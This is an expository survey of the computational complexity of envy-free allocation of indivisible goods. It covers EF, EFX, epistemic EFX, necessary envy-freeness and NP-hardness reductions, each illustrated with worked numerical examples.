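Money can remove the remaining envy. In the example with bundles worth 21 and 19, the agent with 21 pays the other 1, and both end up with 20. Bredereck and colleagues prove that an envy-free allocation with payments always exists if every agent can pay at least 1 − 1/n times the value of her favourite good. A polynomial-time algorithm finds one, even when agents have different valuations. In each round, it gives every agent one good to maximize the total value of that round's goods to their owners. The budget requirement is almost exact, since the problem is NP-complete when each agent's budget is one unit below the value of her favourite good.

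### Hard instances with only 0 and 1

Disagreement between many agents can make the problem hard even when each agent values each good at either 0 or 1. An agent approves a good if she values it at 1, so her value for a bundle is the number of goods in it that she approves.

If all n agents approve the same goods, an EF allocation exists exactly when the number of approved goods is a multiple of n. Ten agents can share 30 approved goods without envy but not 31. *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar test for agents who share a ranking of the goods, possibly with ties. An allocation that is EF for every set of values consistent with the ranking exists exactly when the number of goods in each tied group is a multiple of n.

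If the number of agents is fixed, the problem is also in P, however much the agents disagree. Goods approved by the same agents are of the same kind, so with n agents there are at most 2ⁿ kinds. The unknowns are how many goods of each kind each agent receives. For three agents there are eight kinds and therefore 24 unknown counts, no matter how many goods there are. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* uses a table of possible value combinations, which is also polynomial in size but has about 10¹⁸ entries for three agents and 100 goods, so solving for the 24 counts is the more promising method.

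With many agents who disagree, the problem is NP-complete. Aziz and colleagues prove this in the same paper by reducing a covering problem with l sets to a division problem with 40l agents and 120l goods. Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Division through Information Withholding*, give a shorter proof based on equitable colouring, the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with a given number of colours so that linked points have different colours and every colour covers equally many points.

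The reduction creates a good for every point and every link, and an agent for every link and every colour.

| | goods for links | goods for points |
|---|---|---|
| agent for a link | approves all | approves the two ends of her link |
| agent for a colour | approves none | approves all |

If the network has an equitable colouring, each link agent gets the good for her own link and each colour agent gets the points of her colour. A link agent then values her own bundle and every other link agent's bundle at 1. She values a colour agent's bundle at 1 at most, because the two ends of her link have different colours, so she envies nobody. The colour agents don't envy anyone either, because they have equally many points and place no value on the link goods.

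The other direction takes more work. The proof assumes that the network is connected, that every point has at least two links and that there are at least three colours, which does not make the colouring problem easier. In an EF allocation:

1. Every colour agent has at least one point, since otherwise she would envy whoever has one.
2. No link agent has two links. If one did, every link agent would need two approved goods, and at most one good would be left for the colour agents.
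3. Nobody has both a link and a point. Any agent whose link touches that point would value this bundle at 2 and would need two approved goods herself. Since she can have only one link, she would need a point as well, and the same demand would then pass to her neighbours and through the whole network. Every link agent would end up needing a point, but there are at least as many links as points, and the colour agents need some too.

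So each link agent has exactly one link and no points. The colour agents are identical, so they share all the points in equal numbers. None of them has both ends of a link, because the agent for that link would envy her, and their bundles therefore form an equitable colouring.

Two small networks show that an instance with an EF allocation can closely resemble one without. The first has two triangles, abc and def, plus the links a–d, b–e and c–f. The second has two groups of three points and a link between every two points from different groups. Each network has six points and nine links, with three links at every point, so with three colours each gives 12 agents and 15 goods. In both instances, every link agent approves 11 goods and every colour agent approves six, while nine agents approve each link and six approve each point.

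The first network has an equitable colouring that pairs a with e, b with f, and c with d, so the first instance has an EF allocation. In the second network, only points in the same group can share a colour, and a group of three does not split into pairs, so the second instance has no EF allocation.

Both instances do have PROP allocations, because each agent needs only a twelfth of her total and a single approved good is enough. For 0/1 values in general, Segal-Halevi and his co-authors point out that a standard network-flow algorithm decides PROP existence in polynomial time for any number of agents. The algorithm can calculate in advance how many approved goods each agent needs, whereas under EF that number depends on what the others get.

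The problem is also hard only when agents have many different valuations. In the colouring reduction, every link agent has her own valuation, so the number of agent types grows with the network. With 0/1 values and a fixed number of types t, there are at most 2ᵗ kinds of goods, and an algorithm by Bredereck and colleagues decides in polynomial time whether an EF allocation exists, for any number of agents.

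Another restriction limits how many agents want the same good. *Envy-Free and Efficient Allocations for Graphical Valuations* (2024) treats agents as vertices of a graph and goods as edges, where only the two agents joined by an edge can value that good. Suppose all values are 0 or 1, and an agent approves the goods it values at 1. If every good goes to an agent who approves it, each agent approves at most one good in anyone else's bundle. The allocation is then envy-free if every agent who approves any good receives one, and a standard matching algorithm can decide whether this is possible. If values can be 0, 1 or some other constant d, the problem is hard again, since an agent with a good worth 1 may envy a neighbour with a good worth d.

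The table gives the complexity of EF existence for two or more agents. "Small" values are at most a fixed power of the number of goods, so they can grow with the instance, while "bounded" values never exceed a constant such as 1 or 100.

| agents | bounded values | small values | values of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed number, identical | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| fixed number, different | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
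| any number, identical or of a fixed number of types | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| any number, different | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

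## When do two agents, or identical agents, make the problem easy?

Deciding whether two identical agents can share goods without envy is NP-complete because their bundles must have exactly equal value. Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) and up to any good (EFX) allow a gap of about one good, which makes the problem easy. For identical agents, and for any two agents, an EFX allocation always exists, and finding one takes little more time than sorting the goods. The same holds for EF1, since every EFX allocation is EF1.

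### The greedy rule for identical agents

Graham's scheduling rule also produces an EFX allocation, however it breaks ties. The rule takes the goods in descending order of value and gives each one to the agent whose bundle is worth the least so far. The example below applies it to three agents and goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4.

| good worth | goes to | bundle values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | agent 1 | 8, 0, 0 |
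| 7 | agent 2 | 8, 7, 0 |
| 6 | agent 3 | 8, 7, 6 |
| 5 | agent 3 | 8, 7, 11 |
| 4 | agent 2 | 8, 11, 11 |

Agent 1 has a bundle worth 8 and envies both of the others. Agent 2's bundle would be worth 7 without the good worth 4, and agent 3's would be worth 6 without the good worth 5. Removing the larger good from either bundle would leave even less, so the allocation is EFX, although no envy-free (EF) allocation exists.

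To see why this always works, take two agents i and j, and let g be the last good that j received. Just before j received g, j had the least valuable bundle, so it was worth no more than i's. Agent i's bundle can only have grown since then, so i does not envy j's bundle without g. Because the goods come in descending order of value, no good in j's bundle is worth less than g. Removing any other good instead of g therefore leaves a bundle worth no more, and i does not envy that bundle either.

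This argument does not depend on the size of the values, so the rule is as fast for fifty-digit values as for ratings from 0 to 100.

The agents can even have different values, as long as they rank the goods in the same order. Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden proved this by handing out the goods in descending order of value, using a procedure from Lipton and colleagues. Each good goes to an agent whom nobody envies. If there is no such agent, some of the agents form a ring in which each envies the next, and giving each of them the bundle she envies makes them all better off. Repeating this eventually produces an agent whom nobody envies. When she receives the next good, everyone considers it the least valuable in her bundle, so removing any good from the bundle ends any new envy.

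Plaut and Roughgarden also found a way to repair an existing division among identical agents (described in Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn, *EFX Exists for Three Agents*, 2020). As long as some agent would still envy another after a good was removed from the other's bundle, that good moves to the agent whose bundle is worth least. For example, if two agents have {8, 7, 6} and {5, 4}, their bundles are worth 21 and 9. The first bundle would still be worth 15 without the 6, so the 6 moves and both agents have 15. The greedy rule ends at 17 and 13 on the same goods. The repair happens to reach an EF allocation here, but a repair that always found equal bundles when they exist would solve Partition.

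### Cut and choose for two different agents

Two agents with different valuations can use the greedy rule as the first half of an older procedure, cut and choose. Alice runs the rule with her own values for both bundles, as if Bob were a copy of her. Bob then takes the bundle he prefers, so he does not envy Alice, who gets the other. Alice may envy Bob, but the greedy rule made the two bundles EFX by her values, so the allocation is EFX for her whichever bundle she gets.

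Alice values the five goods g1 to g5 at 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, and Bob values them at 80, 72, 61, 51 and 41. Alice cuts them into {g1, g4, g5}, worth 170 to her, and {g2, g3}, worth 130. Bob values these bundles at 172 and 133 and takes the first. Without g5, the good Alice values least, his bundle would be worth 130 to her, the same as her own, so the allocation is EFX. An EF allocation also exists, in which Alice gets g1 and g2, but cut and choose does not find it.

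The outcome can depend on who cuts. Suppose one agent values four goods at 10, 6, 6 and 8, and the other values them at 10, 5, 5 and 10. If the second agent cuts, she makes two bundles worth 15 each to her, and the first agent takes the one worth 16 to him, so neither envies the other. If the first agent cuts, the most even split he can make is 16 to 14. The second agent values both of those bundles at 15, and if she takes the one he prefers, he envies her.

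The speed depends on additivity. Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues note in *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (2026) that finding an EFX allocation for two agents is PLS-complete when their valuations are submodular, meaning that the value a good adds to a bundle never rises as the bundle grows. PLS is the class of problems of finding a solution that no small change can improve. Such a solution always exists, but reaching it by successive improvements can take exponentially many steps.

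### Three or more different agents

With three agents, cut and choose fails because the two agents who did not cut may want the same bundle. Repairing an existing division also fails, because a good may be worth much more to the agent who loses it than to the agent who receives it.

Chaudhury and colleagues proved that EFX allocations exist for three agents with additive valuations. Their algorithm starts by allocating only some of the goods, then adds the others, rearranging bundles so that the allocation stays EFX. A step may have to make some agent worse off, because they give an instance in which every complete EFX allocation is worse for somebody than a particular partial one. To guarantee progress, they rank the agents in an arbitrary order a, b, c. Each step either raises a's value, or keeps a's value and raises b's, or keeps both and raises c's. There are finitely many allocations,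 so the process ends, and it can end only when every good has an owner. The algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time, which is slower than the search for two agents.

For four or more agents with additive valuations, the existence of EFX allocations was still an open problem at the end of November 2026. Alkassar and colleagues list the cases with a positive answer:

- any number of agents with at most three different valuations among them;
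- any number of agents, if every value is one of two fixed numbers;
- n agents and at most n + 3 goods;
- four agents and at most nine goods.

For four agents, the smallest open case therefore has ten goods. Four agents can divide ten goods in only about a million ways, so a computer can check any single table of values almost instantly, but there are infinitely many tables. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations*, from a collection of unsolved problems, asks for a table that has no EFX allocation and is small enough to check this way.

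Weaker versions of EFX are always achievable for additive agents. One guarantees that each agent values her own bundle at no less than 0.618 times another agent's bundle after any one good is removed from it. Another satisfies EFX but may leave out up to n − 2 goods. A third, epistemic EFX, requires only that, for each agent, some redistribution of the goods she does not receive among the other agents would satisfy EFX for her.

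In *A Counterexample to EFX*, Akrami, Mayorov and colleagues (2026) used SAT solvers to find an instance with three agents and eight goods that has no EFX allocation. They also showed that one always exists with seven goods. The agents in the counterexample have submodular valuations, so it does not settle the additive case. Quanta Magazine covered the discovery in *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026).

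The other result does involve additive agents, but they divide chores, which everyone wants to avoid. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) shows that an EFX allocation of chores may not exist, and according to Epoch AI, counterexamples exist for every number of agents from four upwards. Epoch AI regards this as some evidence that a counterexample for goods also exists, but the evidence is weak because goods and chores often behave differently.

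Whether an EFX allocation always exists matters for complexity. If some instance has none, deciding whether a given instance has one becomes a separate problem, and its complexity is not yet known.

### The cheapest EFX allocation

Finding some EFX allocation for identical agents is easy, but there are often many, and people may want the best one. *Minimizing the Cost of EFx Allocations* (Deltl, 2026) studies identical agents when each assignment of a good has a cost, such as transport to a disaster area. The task is to find an EFX allocation with the lowest total cost.

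Deciding whether there is an EFX allocation within a given cost budget is NP-hard even for two agents. The reduction is from Partition. Given numbers that sum to 2T, it creates a good worth that amount for each number and adds a good worth nothing. Giving a good to agent 1 costs nothing. Giving a good to agent 2 costs what the good is worth, except that the worthless good costs T + 1. The budget for the whole allocation is T.

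At that cost, the worthless good must go to agent 1. Removing it does not change her bundle's value, and EFX requires that agent 2's envy disappear whichever good is removed, so agent 2 cannot envy agent 1. Agent 2's bundle is therefore worth at least T. Its cost equals its value, so it is also worth at most T. Both bundles are then worth exactly T, which solves the Partition instance. Conversely, any equal split gives an EFX allocation of cost T.

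Goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 total 30, and agent 2 can take the goods worth 8 and 7 at a cost of 15. If the last good is worth 6 instead of 4, the total is 32, but no subset of the goods sums to 16. The minimum-cost EFX allocation then gives agent 2 the goods worth 5, 6 and 6, at a cost of 17.

The reduction needs the strict definition of EFX because the weaker one ignores zero-valued goods and would again allow the kind of gap the greedy rule allows.

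With three agents, even a rough approximation is hard. Deltl starts from a form of Partition in which the two groups must also contain equally many numbers. Adding the same large amount to every number makes the extra condition automatic, because groups of different sizes can then no longer have equal sums. The reduction creates a good for each of these enlarged numbers, which again sum to 2T, along with a special good worth T and two worthless goods w1 and w2. For any factor ρ greater than 1, the costs are:

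| | number goods | special good | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 0 | ρ | 0 | ρ |
| agent 2 | 0 | ρ | ρ | 0 |
| agent 3 | ρ | 1 | ρ | ρ |

Any allocation that costs less than ρ must give agent 3 only the special good, give w1 to agent 1 and w2 to agent 2, and divide the number goods between agents 1 and 2. Since each of these two holds a worthless good, EFX allows neither to envy the other, so each must get exactly T. If the numbers can be split equally, there is an EFX allocation of cost 1, and if they can't, every EFX allocation costs at least ρ. An algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than ρ of the lowest cost could tell these cases apart and so solve an NP-hard problem. Since ρ can be any number above 1, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any constant factor unless P = NP.

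These costs are arbitrary, and more regular costs make the problem only partly easier. Suppose each agent's cost is her bundle's value times a factor specific to her, as when one region is harder to reach than another. Finding the cheapest EFX allocation is still NP-hard for two agents, and finding one that costs less than 4/3 times the minimum is NP-hard in general.

As with EF existence, small values make the problem easy when the number of agents is fixed. Deltl's dynamic programme takes time of order nm(S + 1)ⁿ, where S is the total value of the goods. When the number of agents is part of the input, the problem is NP-hard even if all the values are small.

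### The EF1 allocation with the highest Nash welfare

Another way to choose among fair allocations is by Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' values for their bundles. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations*, explain that deciding whether some EF1 allocation reaches a given Nash welfare is strongly NP-complete.

The proof uses the same goods and q identical agents as the 3-Partition reduction for EF existence. The problem is to find an EF1 allocation whose values multiply to at least B^q. The values sum to qB, so their product reaches B^q only if every bundle is worth exactly B. Each agent then gets a triple that sums to B, and the allocation is EF and therefore EF1. For example, with B = 20 and two agents, goods worth 6, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 8 allow a product of 400, but with goods worth 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9 the best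 product is 21 × 19 = 399. This second division is also EF1. The best division is easy to find with six goods, but in large instances finding the last small increase in the product is as hard as solving 3-Partition.

The EF1 requirement does not make the problem harder. Suppose agent i has a bundle worth x and would still envy a bundle worth y after a good worth g was removed from it, so that x < y − g. Moving that good to agent i changes the product of the two values from xy to (x + g)(y − g), an increase of g(y − g − x). An allocation with the largest product therefore has no such envy, and when all goods have positive value it is also EFX. Requiring EFX instead of EF1 would leave the problem just as hard.

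When agents are identical, only maximizing Nash welfare exactly is computationally hard. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that every EF1 allocation among identical agents has at least 69% of the highest possible Nash welfare, and another that the greedy rule comes within a factor of 1.061 of the optimum. They also prove that the guarantee for EF1 allocations approaches 100% as the goods become small compared with an agent's average share. On 3,000 test instances with 2 to 20 agents, a neural network they trained for the task had the same average welfare as the greedy rule to four decimal places, though it beat the greedy rule on more instances than it lost.

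### When there are few more goods than agents

The choice of objective can also decide whether the problem is easy. Lim, Neoh and Teh (2026), in *The Cost of EFX*, study agents with different additive valuations and at most three more goods than agents, a setting where EFX allocations always exist. They measure an allocation by its p-mean welfare, which is

((v₁(A₁)ᵖ + … + vₙ(Aₙ)ᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

The p-mean welfare is the average value at p = 1 and the Nash welfare at p = 0, and it approaches the value of the worst-off agent as p falls towards minus infinity. Smaller p puts more weight on agents who have little. Finding the EFX allocation with the highest p-mean welfare is NP-hard for every fixed p above 0 and up to 1, but takes polynomial time for every fixed p of 0 or less.

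The change at 0 occurs because, when p is 0 or less, the welfare is zero if any agent has nothing she values, so the algorithm only needs to consider allocations in which everyone gets at least one good. When there are at most three more goods than agents, at most three agents have more than one good, and they hold at most six goods between them. The algorithm tries every way to form these larger bundles and choose their owners. A matching algorithm then gives the other agents one good each, using only pairings that keep the allocation EFX.

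When p is positive and agents can value goods at zero, an allocation can score well even if some agents receive nothing of value, and the larger bundles can then contain many goods. Lim and colleagues show that if every agent gives every good a positive value, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for all p up to 1. In that case, everyone must get something whenever there are at least as many goods as agents, because an agent with no goods would envy any bundle of two or more goods even after one was removed.

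They also ask whether an EFX allocation can reach the highest welfare of any allocation, fair or not. This is again NP-hard to decide for p above 0 and polynomial for p of 0 or less. The answer can be no with a single spare good, as this instance, modelled on one of theirs, shows for Nash welfare:

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
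| agent 3 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The highest product is 60 × 50 × 10 = 30,000, reached only by giving g1 and g2 to agent 1, g4 to agent 2, and g3 to agent 3. Agent 3 then values its own bundle at 10 and g1 alone at 20, so the allocation is not EFX. Moving g2 to agent 3 makes the allocation EFX but lowers the product to 50 × 50 × 11 = 27,500.

### When only the rankings are known

Agents often find it easier to rank goods than to assign them numerical values. If an organiser has only strict rankings, the safest standard is necessary envy-freeness, which requires an allocation to be envy-free for every additive valuation consistent with the agents' rankings.

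Counting is enough to test whether the agents' rankings alone guarantee that an allocation is envy-free. For every pair of agents A and B and every number i, A must hold at least as many of her own top i goods as B does. If she does, we can match each of B's goods with a different good of A's that she likes better, so A cannot envy B whatever her exact values are. If the condition fails for some i, A might value her top i goods almost equally and all the others at almost nothing, and then she would envy B.

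For i = 1, the test requires every agent to get her favourite good. Agents with identical strict rankings share a favourite, so they have no necessarily envy-free allocation. In the five-good example, Alice and Bob both rank the goods in the order g1 to g5, so they have no such allocation, although an EF allocation exists for their actual values.

For two agents, deciding whether a necessarily envy-free allocation exists is in P. Aziz, Schlotter and Walsh, in *Control of Fair Division*, use a condition proposed by Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and Christian Klamler. Going down the two rankings, one checks every position i at which both agents have the same set of top i goods. Each agent must hold at least half of this set, so both hold exactly half and i must be even. If every such i is even, a necessarily envy-free allocation exists.

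An algorithm that Brams, Kilgour and Klamler call AL finds it. At each step it looks at each agent's favourite among the remaining goods.

1. If the favourites differ, each agent takes hers.
2. If they coincide, the algorithm offers the good to one agent and the other agent's next choice to the other, and checks whether the allocation so far still passes the count. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries the same with the roles swapped.
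3. If neither works, the good goes on a pile of contested goods that nobody receives.

Suppose Alice ranks four goods in the order a, b, c, d, and Bob ranks them b, c, d, a. Alice takes a and Bob takes b. Both now want c. If Alice gets c and Bob gets d, the counting condition holds for both of them at every position, so the algorithm stops.

If Bob instead ranks the goods b, c, a, d, both agents have the same top three. Dividing all the goods would give one agent at least two of those three, so the other would fail the test. The algorithm puts c and d on the pile. Aziz, Schlotter and Walsh prove that the pile is always as small as possible, so AL finds the fewest goods an organiser must withdraw to make the division envy-free. They give another polynomial-time algorithm that finds the fewest goods to add.

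For three agents, deciding whether a necessarily envy-free allocation of all the goods exists is NP-complete. The proof reduces from Not-All-Equal 3SAT, which asks whether the variables of a formula can be set to true or false so that each clause of three terms has at least one true term and one false term.

The reduction writes the rankings of agents A, B and C as a long series of blocks. Each occurrence of a variable has a block whose contested goods the agents can share in exactly two ways, which stand for "true" and "false". Further blocks force all occurrences of a variable to agree. Each clause then has a block that tests it. Just before the first of these blocks in A's ranking, A holds exactly one more good than each of B and C. The next good must go to her, which puts her two ahead. The three goods after it represent the terms of the clause, and each goes to B or C depending on whether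 its term is true. If all three terms have the same truth value, one agent gets all three goods and holds one more of A's top goods than A does, which rules out the allocation. If the terms differ, neither B nor C gets more than two of the goods, so A still holds at least as many as each of them. A has the same one-good lead at the start of every later clause block. A formula with k clauses becomes a ranking of 66k + 3 goods.

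Aziz, Schlotter and Walsh (2024), in *Computational complexity of necessary envy-freeness*, extend the hardness to every fixed number of agents from three up. Rankings contain no large numbers, so this hardness does not come from the size of the values, unlike the hardness of EF existence for a fixed number of agents. With rankings, an allocation has to pass a comparison for every position in each agent's list, rather than just one for each pair of agents.

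## Why can checking one given allocation be hard with three agents?

The quick checks for EF, EF1 and EFX assume that each agent knows what all the others received. In practice an agent may know only her own bundle. Two standards for that situation require that the other goods could be distributed among the other agents in a way that gives her no reason for envy. Checking whether such a distribution exists is already as hard as Partition with three agents.

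### Judging an allocation from one's own bundle

Aziz, Bouveret and colleagues introduce the first standard in *Knowledge, Fairness, and Social Constraints* with the example of a conference where Ann, Bob and Chloe must review four papers. Each paper goes to one reviewer, and the reviewers value the papers as follows:

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Bob | 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
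| Chloe | 1 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

No allocation is EF. Ann and Bob have the same values, so they need bundles of equal value to avoid envying each other. That happens only if one gets p2 and the other p3, or if both get nothing. In the first case Ann envies Chloe, who holds p1 and p4, because Ann values those two papers at 11 and her own at 6. In the second case Chloe has everything, so Ann and Bob both envy her.

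Suppose Ann gets p1, Bob gets p2 and p3, and Chloe gets p4. Ann values her own paper at 10 and Bob's papers at 12, so she would envy him if she saw what he had. If she knows only that she has p1, she can imagine that one colleague has p2, worth 6 to her, and the other has p3 and p4, worth 7. Chloe values her own paper at 10 and can imagine that one colleague has p1 and p2, worth 7 to her, and the other has p3, worth 6. Bob values his own papers at 12 and envies nobody even in the actual allocation.

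An allocation is epistemically envy-free (EEF) if, for every agent, there is some way to redistribute the goods she did not receive among the other agents so that she envies none of them. The redistribution can differ from agent to agent, and it need not eliminate the other agents' envy.

Caragiannis, Garg and colleagues apply the same idea to EFX in *New Fairness Concepts for Allocating Indivisible Items*. An allocation satisfies epistemic EFX (EEFX) if, for every agent, there is a redistribution in which removing any one good from a bundle she envies would end her envy of it. They call such a redistribution her certificate.

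In one example, an agent holds a single good worth 24 to her. One rival has goods worth 20, 7 and 7 to her, and the other has goods worth 4, 4, 10 and 4. The first rival's bundle would still be worth 27 without one of the 7s, so the allocation fails EFX. But the rivals' goods can be redivided into {20, 4, 4} and {7, 7, 10, 4}. Each of these bundles is worth 28 to her, or 24 without its least valuable good, so the allocation satisfies EEFX for her.

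Whether an allocation satisfies an agent under EEFX depends only on the bundle she holds. Akrami and Rathi (2024), in *Epistemic EFX Allocations Exist for Monotone Valuations*, illustrate this with an agent who holds a good worth 55 to her and values two other goods at 50 each and all the rest at 1. Her two rivals each hold one of the 50s and two goods worth 1 each, so she envies neither. The rivals then make a trade that benefits them both and leaves one with both 50s and a good worth 1. That bundle is worth 100 to her without the small good, so the new allocation fails EFX. It still satisfies EEFX for her because her own bundle has not changed.

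With two agents, all the goods an agent does not hold are in the other bundle. There is nothing to rearrange, so EEF is the same as EF, and EEFX the same as EFX. Aziz and colleagues also study cases in which each agent sees the bundles of some of the others. An agent who sees all but one of the other bundles can work out the last one, so a search is needed only when at least two bundles are hidden from her. Aziz and colleagues remark that checking this version of EEF is easily seen to be hard. They also propose a weaker standard that is easy to check, in which an agent compares the value of her own bundle with the average value of the hidden bundles.

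### Checking epistemic envy-freeness

Every EEF allocation is PROP, just as every EF allocation is, because each agent envies nobody in the redistribution she imagines.

This makes the check easy for identical agents. PROP and EF are equivalent for them, so EEF is equivalent to both, and it is enough to test whether all the bundles have the same value.

Checking whether an allocation is EEF is NP-complete for three agents with different valuations. We can prove hardness by reducing from Partition. Given whole numbers that sum to 2T, create one good for each number, and let agent 1 value each good at its number. Agent 1 holds one further good, which she values at T, and agents 2 and 3 share the number goods in any way that gives each at least one. Agents 2 and 3 each value only one good, which they already hold, so they envy nobody. The allocation is therefore EEF exactly when the number goods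 can be divided into two bundles that agent 1 values at no more than T each. Since she values these goods at 2T in total, both bundles must be worth exactly T to her, which is possible only if the numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums. The problem is in NP because a "yes" can be verified by giving, for each agent, a division of the other goods that leaves her without envy.

For example, suppose the number goods are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, so agent 1 holds a good worth 15. If agent 2 has the goods worth 8, 5 and 4, agent 1 values that bundle at 17 and would envy it. The allocation is still EEF, because the number goods could instead be split into {8, 7} and {6, 5, 4}, each worth 15. If the last good is worth 6 instead of 4 and agent 1's good is worth 16, no such split exists, because no subset of the numbers sums to 16.

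When there are many agents, the problem is hard even with small values and only two types of agent. Take a 3-Partition instance, which asks whether 3q numbers can be split into q triples that each sum to B. Agent 1 values 3q goods at these numbers and holds one more good, which she values at B. Each of the q other agents values every good at 1 and holds three of the 3q goods. Nobody holds more than three goods, so these q agents have no envy. Agent 1 has no envy exactly when she can imagine the others' goods divided into q bundles that she values at B each. Such bundles must be triples that solve the 3-Partition instance.

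### Finding an EEFX allocation

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every instance with additive valuations has an EEFX allocation and that a polynomial-time algorithm finds one:

1. For each agent, sort her values in descending order and treat them as her values for imaginary goods h1, h2, h3 and so on. All agents now rank the goods in the same order.
2. Hand out the imaginary goods in that order with the procedure of Lipton and colleagues, which gives an EFX allocation when all agents have the same ranking.
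3. Write down who received h1, who received h2, and so on.
4. Return to the real goods. The agents pick in the order just written down, each taking her favourite of the goods that are left.

In the conference example, the sorted values are 10, 6, 6 and 1 for all three reviewers. The procedure can give h1 to Ann, h2 to Bob, and h3 and h4 to Chloe. Ann then picks p1, Bob picks p2, and Chloe picks p4 and p3. Chloe's bundle is worth 16 to her, although her two imaginary goods were worth only 7. The allocation is EEFX, but it is not EEF because Bob values his own bundle at 6 and p1 at 10, so he would envy whoever he imagines holding p1.

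The proof compares the real goods with the imaginary ones. If an agent makes the fifth pick, for example, only four goods are gone, so at least one of her five favourites is still available and she picks something worth at least as much to her as h5. Her whole bundle is therefore worth at least as much to her as her imaginary bundle. The goods she misses, taken in order of value, are each worth no more to her than the corresponding goods she missed in the imaginary allocation. So she can imagine them arranged as in that allocation, where she had no envy beyond what EFX allows.

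The algorithm can give each agent this arrangement as a certificate that she can check quickly. An allocation from another source may come without certificates, and Caragiannis and colleagues left open how hard it is to check such an allocation.

EEFX allocations can also be harder to find when valuations aren't additive. According to Akrami and Rathi, these allocations exist for all valuations in which extra goods never reduce a bundle's value. But finding one is PLS-hard even when the agents have identical submodular valuations.

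### Checking EEFX with three identical agents

Checking whether a given allocation is EEFX is NP-complete even for three agents with identical valuations. We derived this result ourselves rather than taking it from a published paper, so we give every step of the proof, which is a reduction from Partition.

Take positive whole numbers x₁, …, xᵣ that sum to 2X, and let K = 2X + 1. All three agents value the following goods in the same way:

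- r number goods, worth K + x₁, …, K + xᵣ;
- r + 2 plain goods, worth K each;
- one large good, worth rK + X.

Agent 1 holds only the large good. Agents 2 and 3 divide the other goods by the greedy rule, so they satisfy EFX towards each other. They also satisfy EFX towards agent 1, because removing her only good leaves her bundle empty. The allocation is therefore EEFX exactly when agent 1 has a certificate.

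She must imagine the 2r + 2 smaller goods split into two bundles, each worth at most rK + X after its least valuable good is removed. If a bundle had r + 2 or more goods, at least r + 1 would remain after the removal, and they would be worth at least (r + 1)K. This exceeds rK + X because K is larger than X, so each bundle has exactly r + 1 goods.

There are only r number goods, so each bundle contains at least one plain good, which is its least valuable good. Without it, the bundle is worth rK plus the sum of its numbers xⱼ. This sum can be at most X. Since the numbers total 2X, the numbers in each bundle must sum to exactly X.

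Conversely, if the numbers split into two sets with equal sums, she can put one set in each bundle and add plain goods until both bundles have r + 1 goods. There are just enough plain goods. She is therefore satisfied exactly when the Partition instance has a solution.

Here are three instances. The fourth column shows what the two smaller bundles are worth to agent 1 after the removal, in the most even arrangement with r + 1 goods in each.

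| numbers | agent 1 holds | K | best arrangement after the removal | EEFX? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 24 | 7 | 24 and 24 | yes |
| 1, 1, 4 | 24 | 7 | 25 and 23 | no |
| 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 170 | 31 | 170 and 170 | yes |

In the first instance, the number goods are worth 8, 9 and 10, and the certificate is {8, 9, 7, 7} and {10, 7, 7, 7}. In the second, they are worth 8, 8 and 11. Whichever bundle has the 11 needs three other goods, and it is worth at least 25 after the removal.

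In the third instance, the greedy rule splits the numbers into 17 and 13, so the bundles of agents 2 and 3 are worth 172 and 168 after the removal. Agent 1's bundle is worth 170, which is less than 172, so the allocation is not EFX. It is EEFX, because she can imagine splitting the numbers into 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, which both sum to 15.

When agents have identical valuations, EEF is easy to check, but EEFX can still be hard. EEF requires their bundles to have exactly equal value, so checking an allocation only means comparing those values. EEFX allows a gap of about one good, and in the reduction agent 1's bundle is worth less than a third of the total. The check therefore depends on whether the remaining goods can be divided between the other two agents within that gap.

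All the goods have positive value, so the strict and weak definitions of EFX give the same result. To extend the hardness to any fixed number of agents above three, we give each additional agent one good worth more than all the original goods together. Agent 1 must imagine each of these large goods alone in a bundle, because if it shared a bundle with a smaller good, removing the smaller good would still leave more than her own bundle is worth. Filling the other two bundles is then the same problem as with three agents.

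### Small values and many agents

When the number of agents is fixed and the values are small, a dynamic programme can check EEFX. Suppose the agent's bundle is worth a. The algorithm takes the goods she does not hold in descending order of value and adds each to an imagined bundle that is worth at most a before the addition. If it can place all the goods this way, she has a certificate. The last good added to a bundle is the least valuable one in it, so the bundle is worth at most a without that good, as EFX requires.

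With three agents, the algorithm only needs to record the possible values of one imagined bundle, since the other holds the remaining goods. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of goods times their total value. For 50 goods with values from 0 to 100, that is at most 250,000 steps for each agent. With n agents, the running time depends on the total value raised to the power n − 2.

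The same rule shows that an agent who has at least 1/n of her total value always has a certificate. If she gives each good to the imagined bundle worth the least so far, that bundle is worth at most a before the good is added. Otherwise all n − 1 imagined bundles would be worth more than a, and together they would exceed the value of everything she does not hold. Checking can therefore be hard only for agents who have less than their proportional share.

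When the number of agents is part of the input, checking is hard even if the values are small. The reduction is from 3-Partition, which asks whether 3q numbers y₁, …, y₃q can be split into q triples that each sum to B. It uses q + 1 agents with identical valuations and any whole number K larger than B. Agent 1 holds one good worth 6K + B. The greedy rule divides 3q number goods, worth K + yⱼ, and 4q plain goods, worth K each, among the other q agents. As before, only agent 1 can lack a certificate.

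She has to imagine q bundles, each worth at most 6K + B after losing its least valuable good.

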